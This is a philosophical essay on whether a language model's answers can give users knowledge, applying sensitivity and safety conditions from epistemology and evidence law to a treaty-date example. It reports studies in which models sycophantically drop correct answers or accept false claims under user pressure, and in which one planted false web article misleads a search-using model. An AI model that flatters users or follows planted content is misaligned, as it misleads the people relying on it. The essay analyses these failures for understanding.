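A model's success rate, even on the right group of questions, doesn't show whether its answer "1887" depends on when the two states signed. The answer depends on the date if the model would have said "1888" had they signed in 1888. If the model would still have said "1887", a user's belief in that answer is true only by luck.

Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity* traces the idea to work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman in the 1970s and above all to Robert Nozick's 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. Nozick held that sensitivity is necessary for all knowledge.

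### A strict test and a looser one

The same test works for evidence. In the strict form of the test, which Smith uses, evidence is sensitive to a claim if the evidence would not have existed had the claim been false. This means the evidence is absent from all of the closest possible worlds in which the claim is false. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* bases an account of knowledge on this idea, in which a true belief is knowledge if and only if the believer's reasons would not have obtained had the belief been untrue.

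Enoch and colleagues use a looser test, which requires only that the person would "most probably" not have believed the claim had it been false. Their newspaper example shows why they need "most probably". If the ticket had won, the paper would almost certainly have printed its numbers. But a misprint takes only a small slip, so a world where the ticket won and the paper misprinted the numbers may be as close to ours as one where it won and the paper printed them correctly. The reader's belief that the ticket lost could therefore fail the strict test but still pass the looser one.

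The two tests can also disagree about language models, because the software usually draws the answer at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the states had signed in 1888, the trained model would have given "1888" a probability of 0.55 and "1887" a probability of 0.1. One run in ten would still have produced "1887", differing from the other runs only in the random draw. The answer "1887" therefore fails the strict test but passes the looser one.

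"Most probably" refers to what would have happened in this case, which can differ from what usually happens in similar ones. The model that guessed the engineer MacGregor's birthplace from his name seldom answers "Scotland" for engineers born elsewhere, but its answer about MacGregor was not sensitive to where he was born. If he had been born in London to the same parents, he would still have had his surname, and the model would still have answered "Scotland".

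Nozick added that the method of forming the belief has to stay the same. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, her family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still seems to know that he is well, because she can see him, whereas in the other case she would have relied on her family's word. For a language model, keeping the method fixed means asking what the same system would have answered with the same settings, such as access to search.

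### Buses, gatecrashers and incentives

The two versions of Blue Bus differ in sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses, and a court that relied on its market share would still have found against it. But the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one if nothing else differs, not that all knowledge must be sensitive.

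They also deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge. The other accepts other kinds of evidence too, but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism, and it is hard to disagree.

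So they look for a practical reason to distrust statistics, and adapt one from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. Someone deciding whether to commit a crime can't change the character they already have, so a court that convicts people for their character gives them little reason to obey the law this time. The same problem arises if John is deciding whether to buy a ticket at a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to pay.

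The law deters John from sneaking in only if he can correctly think, "If I don't sneak in, they won't punish me." Once he has sneaked in and is on trial, the same fact is that the court would not have punished him if he had paid, which is what sensitivity means here. Enoch and colleagues conclude that courts have a reason to care about sensitivity because it affects behavior, whatever its connection with knowledge.

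The argument works better for some cases than for others. A bus company decides how long its drivers work and what precautions to take, not whether to have a particular accident, and Enoch and colleagues concede that how statistical evidence affects such decisions is an open question. They think DNA evidence passes the test, since investigators would probably not have found the suspect's DNA at the scene if the suspect hadn't committed the crime. Enoch and Fisher later proposed, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, that the admissibility of statistics should depend on the type of offense. None of this helps the treaty user, because no rule about what to believe today could have affected the date on which the two states signed.

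### Smith's objections

Suppose the eyewitness is lying and the bus belonged to another company. Then the closest world in which her claim is false is our own, and she made the claim anyway. Evidence for a false claim is therefore never sensitive to it. Smith points out that a court with no reason to doubt the witness could still properly find against Blue Bus. In his view, the looser test doesn't help, because she would presumably have told the same lie in most worlds that differ only slightly from ours.

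The verdict could still be right. The witness may have seen a Blue Bus bus and truthfully said so, while secretly being ready to blame the company whatever she saw. Her testimony is then insensitive, but the court has the same evidence as it would from an unbiased witness.

Smith also gives an example in which statistical evidence is sensitive. Suppose Joe, one of the hundred people who carried televisions out of the store, stole his only because he saw the looting. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without a television. The evidence would then have been that 98 of 99 televisions were stolen, and police would not have found Joe carrying one. So the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt, but a court still shouldn't convict him on it.

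The example also shows why a court can't use sensitivity as a standard of proof. The evidence may be sensitive if Joe is guilty but isn't if he is the one paying customer, so the court would have to know whether he was guilty before it could apply the test.

Enoch and colleagues anticipate the problem of the bad witness in a footnote. They reply that any evidence can be bad, but statistical evidence differs in failing the test even when it is good. Smith describes this as the view that testimony is sensitive in the best cases. He says Joe's case refutes this view if it means only that testimony can be sensitive and statistics can't, but he allows that someone might develop the idea differently.

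One way to do so is to specify the alternative more carefully. The court already knows that Joe walked out with a television, and must decide whether he stole it or paid for it. If he had paid, police would still have stopped him with a television and no receipt, and nearly all the other televisions would still have been stolen. The evidence is therefore insensitive relative to that alternative, which is the right result. Testimony from a witness who had watched the till would be sensitive, because the witness would have seen him pay.

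The word "good" is harder to deal with, because if a good witness is one whose report depends on what happened, then good testimony is trivially sensitive. A more useful proposal is that the court needs reason to think the report depends on what happened. It can get this by asking where the witness stood and whether she has a grudge. A court could then be misled without having done anything wrong. But if its only reason is that most witnesses like her are right, it is again relying on statistics about similar cases.

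Under this proposal, an answer can justify the treaty user's belief even if it isn't sensitive, as long as the user has reason to think it is sensitive. That fits the case of the two users who ask the same model about different treaties, where one gets a wrong year. The wrong answer can't be sensitive, but both users may have equally good reason to think their answers are.

### Which answers depend on the facts

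Users can't see inside a model, but the kind of question often gives some indication of whether the model would have answered differently had the facts been different. The Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1919, and many documents give that year. If it had been signed in 1920, they would have given 1920, and so would a model trained on them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this derivative answerability, meaning that corrections people made to the written record can survive training and still affect the model's output. Reynolds uses the term to describe how errors get corrected, not as a condition on knowledge like Nozick's.

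However, the model's answer depends on when the treaty was signed only through the record. Suppose a government wanted its fishing treaty to look older than a rival's and would have dated it 1887 no matter when it was signed. The model's answer would then depend on the official date but not on when the signing took place.

Training doesn't reliably remove errors of this kind. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct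 solutions got less than half at every model size, between 44% and 49%. A different false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, got slightly less probability than the correct solutions. A wrong date that every later historian copied from one book is more like the consistent rule than the random errors.

If the model has no record of the treaty and picks a typical year, its answer is insensitive even when it is right. True claims that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, help reveal this tendency. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used such claims to test whether models follow what is true or what sounds true, and found that they switched back and forth between the two during pretraining instead of steadily improving.

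A model's answer can also be false because the fact changed after training. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these answers from ones that were already wrong when the training data ended. In an example of the second kind, a Llama 2 model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club PSG in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, and Tuchel had left before the model's training data ended in September 2022.

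A correct answer about the present can be insensitive. Suppose a model without search, whose training text ends in June, correctly names a club's coach in December. The closest world in which that answer is false is probably one where the club fired the coach in the autumn, and the model would still have given the same name. The same model's correct answer about who coached the club in 2019 could nevertheless be sensitive.

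Search can restore the connection if the page is up to date and the model follows it. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested how models use what they read by changing only the facts supplied with each question. When the supplied facts were wrong, Llama 3.1 mostly declined to answer questions it could answer correctly unaided. It gave the right answer only 12% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With AdaCAD, a technique that pushes a model toward its sources when they conflict with what it would otherwise answer, it was wrong 70% of the time. But AdaCAD gave the best results of any method tested when the supplied facts were right.

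This trade-off affects every method that handles such conflicts by a fixed rule. If π is the share of sources that are correct, the rule's average score is π times its score on correct sources plus (1 − π) times its score on incorrect ones. Suppose a method has a net score of 70 with correct sources and −65 with incorrect ones, roughly what Pham Van and Tran found for methods that follow their sources. It averages about 57 if nine in ten sources are correct, but 2.5 if half are.

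A single false article can mislead a model even when several accurate ones are available. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built small artificial internets about invented people and events, and had models search them for answers. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 18%. Several independent articles supported each true claim, and the model could have kept searching, but it rarely did, and it stayed confident when it was wrong.

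Models sometimes make the opposite mistake. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a Mistral model that was told Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. When asked who lives in Russia, the model answered that neither does, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. It would presumably have given the same answer wherever Li Wei lived.

### When the user supplies the answer

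Suppose the user, who only vaguely remembers the treaty, asks, "It was 1887, wasn't it?" and the model agrees. If the treaty had dated from 1888, the user might well have asked the same question, and a model that tends to agree with users would still have said yes, so its "yes" would give the user no evidence about the date.

AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured it by replaying conversations with and without a line in which the user objects to the model's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt without giving an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more strongly to the doubt than to the opinion, and neither affected Claude Opus 5. On average, the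 effects were almost 40 points larger for questions on which a model's answers were nearly evenly split without the objection. A model with no clear record of an obscure treaty may be similarly split on its date, and so more easily swayed when a user suggests a year.

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so these results don't show whether the models moved toward the truth or away from it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models answered questions with known answers and then faced objections. These objections led them to switch to a wrong answer in about 42 or 43% of the cases where they had been right, but to the right answer in only 12 to 14% of the cases where they had been wrong.

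The wording of a false statement also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave open models 19 kinds of false statement about facts the models had otherwise answered correctly. "Remember that London is the capital of France" was more persuasive than "My brother believes the capital of France is London". Talking to the model as if to a child was also unusually effective. Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to be less easily persuaded than smaller ones, but Qwen models trained to follow instructions remained easy to persuade at most sizes.

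A user can also build a false claim into a request without asking whether it is true. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into prompts with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Models from 2025 that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. Stronger wording made them agree more often with both true and false claims.

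People also ask questions with false assumptions in ordinary life. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption, and found that models answered these as fluently as the others. A reader therefore can't tell from a model's fluent explanation of something whether it happened.

### A changed prompt is not a changed world

These experiments change the text a model reads but not the facts, whereas sensitivity concerns what the model would have said if the fact, and everything that depends on it, had been different. If the treaty had dated from 1888, an accurate archive page would have given that date, and a model that copies its sources would have answered "1888". Copying therefore makes a model's answers sensitive when its sources are accurate, although it also allows a planted false page to mislead the model. A model that ignored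 every altered page would do well in the experiments but might also ignore accurate news that a club had changed its coach.

Pressure from users raises a similar problem. If a model abandons a right answer when a user objects, something other than the fact can determine what it says. But a model that never changes its answer might also have kept answering "1887" if the correct year had been 1888. The results of sycophancy tests also depend on details unrelated to truth. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that these tests usually fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer, as if these choices made no difference.

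Asking about things that don't exist comes closer to the test, because any claim that they exist is false. *PhantomBench* recombines parts of real names and terms to make over 62,000 new ones, leaving out any that appear in a collection of more than three billion documents. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash treated about 6% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, 14% when asked for a date and 42% when asked what they meant. Search often helps, since finding no matches gives a model a reason to decline.

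These results suggest that a model might still have given a year for the fishing treaty if there had been no such treaty. They don't establish this, because asking about an invented treaty is different from asking about the actual treaty in a world where nobody signed it. But *PhantomBench* also found that models that declined more questions about invented things tended to decline more about rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, so the comparison provides some evidence when the treaty is obscure.

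Changing the training text comes closer still, because if history had gone differently, many documents would have differed in the same way and a model would have learned from them. Krestnikov imitated this on a small scale by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. But the models also saw the original paragraphs, which wouldn't exist in a world with a different history. A full test for one treaty would mean changing its date everywhere in the training text and retraining the model, which nobody is likely to do just to check one answer.

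### Where the test is empty

This kind of experiment can't help with mathematics. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 in every possible world, so there is no world in which a model answers "408" and is wrong. On Lewis's account, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true, so a belief that the product is 408 counts as sensitive even if it comes from a model that picked the digits at random. Since false beliefs always fail the test, in mathematics it only separates true beliefs from false ones, and a user would have to know which are true before applying it.

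This is a serious gap, because calculation is one of the things language models now do best. The gap also hides important differences between models. When Huang and Zhang pressed models on arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without any written work. If both had first answered "408", both answers would have passed the test.

One can instead ask whether the model would also have got 17 times 25 right. This is a sensible check, and a model that picks digits at random would almost certainly fail it. But it tests whether the model's method could easily have produced a false answer to a similar question, which is different from whether the model would have said "408" if that had been false.

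## Could the answer easily have been false?

Suppose a user asks for the product of 17 and 24, and a model that picks digits at random prints "408". The user's resulting belief is true, but the model could just as easily have printed 512. Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false, given the way it was formed. In terms of possible worlds, the belief must be true in the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

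Sensitivity depends on what the person would believe in the closest world where the claim is false, however remote that world is, whereas safety depends only on nearby worlds. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre discuss Ernest Sosa's example of a belief that can be safe but insensitive. Someone drops a trash bag down a chute and a little later believes, and seems to know, that it has reached the basement. If it hadn't, it would have snagged on the way down, and the person would still have believed that it had arrived, so the belief is insensitive. But bags almost never snag, and the belief is safe if a world in which this one snags is remote.

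Suppose the two governments had settled on 1887 long in advance, so that they signed the treaty in that year in every close world. The belief that the treaty dates from 1887 is then true in every close world where anyone holds it, even if the model guessed the year. In a close world where the random draw produces "1886", the user has a different belief, which is false. To count the guess as unsafe, we therefore have to ask whether the user could easily have got some false answer to the same question. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, similarly distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a believer who is safe from error, and argues that people who want right answers need to be safe from error.

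### Lotteries and misprints

On Pritchard's account, safety explains why a ticket holder can learn that the ticket has lost from a newspaper but not from the odds. A world where the ticket wins is close, so the belief based on the odds is unsafe. A respected newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers, so its readers could not easily go wrong. Pritchard asks unconvinced readers to imagine holding a ticket that an acquaintance tears up just because the odds were so long. He thinks they would be appalled and would say the acquaintance didn't know it was a losing ticket. But tearing up the ticket would be appalling anyway, since it gained nothing and risked someone else's fortune.

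Newspapers sometimes misprint lottery results. *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009) argued that neither Pritchard's version of safety nor his revision of it solves the lottery puzzle. One difficulty is how many close worlds the belief must be true in. If it must be true in all of them, a single close world with a misprint means that the newspaper's reader doesn't know the result. If it need only be true in most, a ticket holder who relies on the odds also knows that the ticket is a loser, since it loses in nearly every close world. A compromise requires the belief to be true in most close worlds and in all of the very closest. That works only if the very closest worlds include one where the ticket wins but none where the newspaper misleads its reader.

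The reader who holds a ticket does have an advantage over someone who relies on the odds. This reader would miss a win only if the balls had fallen differently and the paper had also printed the wrong numbers, whereas someone relying on the odds would be wrong if the balls alone had fallen differently. A reader without a ticket who just wants to know which numbers came up does not have this advantage, because a misprint is enough to mislead them. The treaty user, who wants to know a date, is more like the reader without a ticket.

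Zhao and Baumann argue in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* that safety accounts struggle to exclude lottery beliefs without also excluding obvious cases of ordinary knowledge. Enoch and Spectre make the same point with the trash bag, asking why a world where the ticket wins should be close if a world where the bag snags isn't. Sosa, who defends a version of safety, thinks people may know their tickets will lose. *How to play the lottery safely* rejects both Pritchard's and Sosa's solutions and adds a condition about a person's awareness of nearby ways of being wrong. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) concludes that possible worlds have no advantage over probability here.

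Another of Sosa's examples applies to language models. A million operators answer questions about Apple products, and one of them is a liar. A caller randomly connected to an honest operator seems to learn the answer, although the call could just as easily have gone to the liar. A model's random draw works much like the random routing of these calls. If safety requires truth in every close world, a model that gives the right year in all but one of a million runs can't give anyone knowledge, and neither can the operators. That requirement is too strict. It would also mean that developers could remove the problem by setting the software to always pick the most likely answer, which wouldn't make the model any better informed.

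A combination of safe beliefs can also be improbable. Suppose someone drops a hundred trash bags down a chute, each with a 1% chance of snagging, and knows of each bag that it arrived. If people can know whatever follows from things they know, this person can know that all hundred arrived, though the probability is only about 37%. Enoch and Spectre regard this as a problem for safety. The same problem would arise for a model's report containing a hundred separate claims, each of them safe.

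### Pardo on evidence in court

Pardo (2018), in *Safety vs. Sensitivity*, argues that safety affects the quality of legal evidence, while sensitivity matters little to it. He also thinks safety better explains how courts weigh evidence, which evidence they admit and what standards of proof they use. He doesn't claim safety explains everything about evidence law, and his argument doesn't depend on whether knowledge requires safety.

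In one of Pardo's examples, the law forbids possessing 500 grams or more of a drug. A chemist testifies that the defendant had over a kilogram, using a method that overstates weights by up to a gram. Pardo thinks that in the closest world where the defendant is innocent, he had just under 500 grams, and the chemist would still have put the weight above the limit. The testimony is therefore insensitive, but there is nothing wrong with it, because an error of at most a gram could not make an amount under 500 grams measure over a kilogram.

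Enoch and Spectre reply that in the closest world where the defendant is innocent, he need not have had the legal weight nearest to the actual one. If the drug comes in 200-gram packets, he might have had 400 grams. If only a kilogram made the risk worthwhile, he would have had none. In both cases the chemist would have reported a legal weight, so the evidence is sensitive after all.

Enoch and Spectre also dispute how Pardo applies safety to the Blue Bus case, where the company's market share and the witness's accuracy are both 70%. Pardo considers ten accidents caused by red buses. A court that relied on market share would wrongly blame Blue Bus in all ten, while the witness would be wrong in only about three. Enoch and Spectre call this choice tendentious because, in ten accidents caused by blue buses, a court that relied on market share would make no errors and the witness would still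 be wrong in about three. In a typical mix of seven blue-bus accidents and three red-bus ones, either kind of evidence would lead to about three errors.

A witness who is wrong 30% of the time could also easily have been wrong about this bus, so a verdict based on her testimony isn't safe either. But a verdict based on market share can be safe. Enoch and Spectre point out that if the Red Bus Company has much stricter safety rules, a world in which one of its buses caused the accident may be remote, yet the evidence against Blue Bus is just as suspect. Vandenburgh makes a similar point about the missing phone in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*. If Jake often steals and Barbara is so rich that stealing has never occurred to her, she could not easily have been the thief. A belief in Jake's guilt based only on crime statistics about men is then safe, but it still doesn't seem to be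 knowledge.

These examples count heavily against safety as an explanation of why courts prefer the witness. Knowledge might still require safety, though, and Pritchard's case against language models depends on that.

### Pritchard's parachute

Pritchard argues that all trust involves reliance, and that relying on something is appropriate only if it could not easily let us down. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail each time the skydiver pulls the cord. The parachute is statistically reliable, but in his view it isn't trustworthy, because it could easily fail to open. He says skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily end up without an open parachute, not because the main one often fails.

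The example doesn't clearly separate fragility from probability, because a 1% chance of death is intolerable whatever causes it. A better test would compare a parachute that always nearly fails, but fails only once in a billion jumps, with a sturdier one that fails once in a hundred. Most people would surely choose the first. For parachutes, then, the probability of failure seems to matter more than how close each jump comes to disaster.

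Pritchard's next premise is that knowledge also requires safety, which he supports with the lottery example. Vandenburgh discusses one apparent counterexample, based on a case by the philosopher Juan Comesaña. Judy tells John, correctly, that a party is at Andy's house. Andy doesn't want John there and would have moved the party if he had heard that John was coming, but John happened to introduce himself to Judy as Jack. John could easily have been wrong about where the party was, yet he seems to know.

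Pritchard then argues that generative AI is unsafe because it is indifferent to truth, a trait he calls "epistemic indifference", following Johan Fredrikzon. He thinks a model that hallucinates is neither trying to be accurate, as a confused expert is, nor concealing what it believes, as a liar does. It usually gives accurate answers because it learned to imitate experts, but its indifference means it will also easily produce false ones, often in surprising ways. If so, nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting it, however high its success rate. A user who looks out for errors and checks the answer can still gain knowledge, because the belief then has a safe basis.

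The step from indifference to unsafety is weak. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but someone who reads a good one could not easily go wrong. How easily a source could be wrong depends on how it works and what someone uses it for, and its lack of concern for truth doesn't settle either. Hallucinations show that models easily go wrong on some questions, but not that a model could easily get Einstein's birthday wrong.

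Even if the whole argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about knowledge. Safe beliefs are always true, so if justification required safety, no false belief could be justified, and few philosophers would accept that result. Pritchard's conclusion implies that the treaty user shouldn't believe "1887" only if we add another premise, such as that people ought to believe only what they know. Vandenburgh relies on such a premise in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, instead defines safety using worlds that are possible as far as the believer knows, and applies this notion to justification as well as knowledge.

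### What counts as the same method

Whether a belief is safe depends on the method used to form it, which we can describe broadly or narrowly. If the treaty user's method is "asking a chatbot", the close worlds include some where a weaker model answers without searching, so the user could easily have gone wrong. If it is "asking this model, with search, for the date of a treaty that a public archive lists", a mistake may be much less likely.

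Pritchard defines the method of forming beliefs fairly narrowly when he discusses newspapers. He says people can learn lottery results from a respected newspaper, not from anything in print. Someone who believed whatever they saw in print could easily be misled, but nobody concludes from this that people can't learn from newspapers. If he counts "reading a respected newspaper" as a method, he needs a reason to treat "generative AI" as a single method for all models and questions.

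The method can also be described too narrowly. Suppose we describe it as asking this model this question on a run where the random draw yields "1887". If 1887 is the right year, that method can't produce an error, and by the same reasoning every lucky guess counts as safe. A sensible description would leave out the random draw and include whatever stays the same when the user asks again, such as the model, its access to search and the type of question. This still doesn't settle how narrow the type of question should be. Pardo's notes quote the philosopher Peter Baumann, who suspects that this "generality problem" has no solution.

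An example by Alvin Goldman shows how much the choice matters. A driver passes through an area full of barn façades, which look just like barns from the road, and happens to look at the one real barn. The driver's eyesight is fine, and the barn itself causes the belief that it is a barn. Many philosophers still deny that the driver knows this, because the driver could easily have been looking at a façade. Vandenburgh agrees with them, though experiments suggest that many non-philosophers think the driver does know.

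Dates of obscure treaties may be like barns in an area full of fake ones. Suppose a model has a record of one such treaty but makes up the dates of most others. If the method is "asking this model about obscure treaties", a user who happens to ask about the recorded one could easily have got an invented date and so lacks knowledge, even though the signing led to the record and the record led to the answer. If the method covers only treaties of which the model has a record, the belief is safe, even though the user can't tell which treaties those are.

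### The space above the shoulders

High accuracy can also hide a system's reliance on something that could easily have been different. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh gives an example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, in which a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with and without Covid come from different collections, which also differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use that difference, among others, and does very well on the hospital's tests.

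If the model correctly diagnoses a patient partly because of how they were standing, a healthy patient standing the same way might have got the same diagnosis. To test for this, DeGrave and colleagues made images that paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. A test on more images from the same two collections wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the background would still have matched the diagnosis. Similarly, a language model that infers an engineer's birthplace from his Scottish surname could easily have been wrong.

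Using an irrelevant feature doesn't always make a system unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to work out whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which can be 0 or 1. The program calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if the result is above 0.5. When *x* is 0 the result is 0, and when *x* is 1 the result is 1 or 1.3, so the answer is always right even though *y* enters the calculation. So a developer who discovers that irrelevant words in a prompt affect a model's internal workings still has to find out whether those words could change its answer.

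Safety can also depend on where people use a system. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It may be safe in a town without SARS, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient tested could easily have been one with SARS. Likewise, a language model that confuses two treaties with similar names may be safe for users who ask about ordinary history but unsafe for specialists in the region those treaties concern.

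In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh defines safety by what could have caused the evidence instead of by which possibilities are close. Evidence for a fact can have some other cause, as when a rock in a field looks like a sheep. Vandenburgh counts such a possibility only if it is likely given the evidence or is what actually happened. A belief is causally safe if it is true in every possibility that counts. On this account, someone who mistakes a rock for a sheep doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field, even if there is one behind the rock that could not easily have been elsewhere. In the treaty case, the user can gain knowledge from a date the model recalls, unless the model is likely to guess about treaties like this one. If the model did guess, the user doesn't gain knowledge, even if it was certain that the states would sign in 1887.

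### Pixels, planted pages and quick retractions

Pritchard points to errors about images to support his claim that generative AI is unsafe. A system may describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to the human eye. He cites Su and colleagues (2019), who changed an image classifier's output by altering a single pixel. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), the philosopher Nikolaj Pedersen also used research on image classifiers to argue that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe and so aren't knowledge.

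This evidence doesn't transfer easily to a language model that answers a question about a treaty. A classifier chooses a label for an image, and Su and colleagues had to search for a pixel that would change it. Vandenburgh argues that such attacks undermine knowledge only where they are likely to occur. A trickster could disguise mules as zebras, but people at an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. On this view, a classifier's answers aren't unsafe in a hospital where nobody is attacking it just because it can be fooled.

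Attacks are a greater concern when a model searches the web, because anyone can publish a page. In Shah and Ozgur's artificial internet, one well-placed false article was enough to mislead GPT-5. Vandenburgh's example is social media, where fake stories and photographs may become so common that nobody can know a real one is real without further evidence. Far more people have a motive to plant false claims about a product or a politician than to plant a false date for a minor fishing treaty.

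Pritchard also relies on how readily models retract false statements when a user points them out. He thinks a confused speaker wouldn't give in so easily and a liar would stick to the story, so quick retraction is a sign of indifference. The two small models described earlier also retracted right answers, and did so more readily than wrong ones, which supports his suspicion that something other than truth was guiding them. Claude Opus 5 kept to its answers on moral questions, so not all generative AI retracts readily, though a model that never retracts could still be wrong from the start.

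### Asking twenty times

A check on an answer is useful when it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the answer. The easiest check on a model's answer is to ask again, but the model may well repeat its mistake.

Suppose the user asks for the treaty's date in twenty separate conversations, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model gives 1887 seventeen times, 1886 twice and 1878 once. That is 85% for 1887, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. If 1887 is right, three of the twenty runs would have misled the user. The user's belief is then unsafe if safety requires it to be true in all close worlds, but safe if it only has to be true in most.

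Researchers can summarize the spread with a measure called semantic entropy. They first group answers that mean the same, so that "1887" and "They signed it in 1887" count together. If *p* is the share of runs in each group, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

For shares of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.52. It is 0 if every run agrees and about 1.61 if the runs divide evenly among five years. Without the grouping, a model that gave the same date in twenty different wordings would look completely uncertain.

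Repeating a question in the same words tests only whether the answer changes with the random draw. The user could easily have worded the question differently, so it makes sense to vary the wording too. Saynova and colleagues treated an answer that changed with the wording as a guess. Changing the language is a harder test, because a model may have learned the treaty's date from documents in only one language. If it answers 1887 in French and 1886 in English, it may have learned the date from French documents and be guessing in English, so the disagreement doesn't show that both answers are guesses.

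Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how stable a model's internal support for a claim is. Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but whose support for the Oslo claim is more fragile because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. They trained a program called a probe to detect from a model's internal state whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *P* is a claim it treats as true and *x* is another claim it doesn't treat as false. The stability of *P* is the fraction of these other claims that leave *P*'s estimated probability above a threshold, which they set at the lowest probability of any statement the probe classed as true.

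Across twelve models from 2024 and early 2025, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what drugs treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A claim's probability alone explained less than half of the variation. Dies and colleagues then paired claims of similar probability but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each. The model's support for the less stable claims moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was clear in only 11 of these combinations, and in one other it was clear in the opposite direction. They note that a wrong judgment would be highly stable if it resisted all counterevidence.

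So agreement among the twenty runs is limited evidence, even if all of them give 1887. A model that gives some other year 14% of the time will still produce twenty matching answers in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, a mistake that many websites have copied will probably appear in every run, and the model may also give the date of a more famous treaty every time. Agreement also means little if the software always picks the most likely answer.

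Suppose, with invented numbers, that all twenty runs agree on 90% of the questions where the model's usual answer is right and on 30% of those where it is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the usual answer is right 80% of the time, agreement raises the odds from 4:1 to 12:1, or a probability of about 92%. A thousand runs would hardly improve on that, because the model would repeat the widely copied mistakes in those runs too. Agreement among twenty witnesses who make their mistakes independently is much stronger evidence. If each is right 70% of the time about whether a bus was blue or grey, and all of them say blue, the odds that it was blue go up by a factor of about 23 million.

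An answer can be stable and true and still be a guess. A model might answer 1887 every time because that is a typical year for fishing treaties, and these two states might happen to have signed theirs that year. Repeating or rewording the question might never reveal this. Asking about other minor fishing treaties could reveal it, if the user can look up their dates and the model answers 1887 for those too.

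## Would a wrong answer call for an explanation?

Suppose the treaty dates from 1886, but the model answered "1887". A historian may have misread the gazette, and later writers may have copied the mistake. Or the model may have had no record of the treaty and picked a typical year, in which case there is little more to explain. Smith, who rejects sensitivity as a standard of proof, thinks a difference of this kind explains why a court may rely on a witness but not on a market share.

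### Normal and frequent

Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* describes a computer that uses a random number to set its background color each time it starts. One number in a million makes the background red, and all the others make it blue. The owner switches the computer on and leaves the room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random numbers, walks in and sees a blue background.

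The owner's evidence makes it 99.9999% likely that the background is blue. Bruce's evidence makes it less likely, because he could be hallucinating or a colored light could be shining on the screen. Yet Bruce is entitled to say that the background is blue, while the owner should say only that it very probably is. If Bruce is wrong, something must have interfered with his eyesight or the lighting, whereas the owner could be wrong just because the computer happened to pick the red number.

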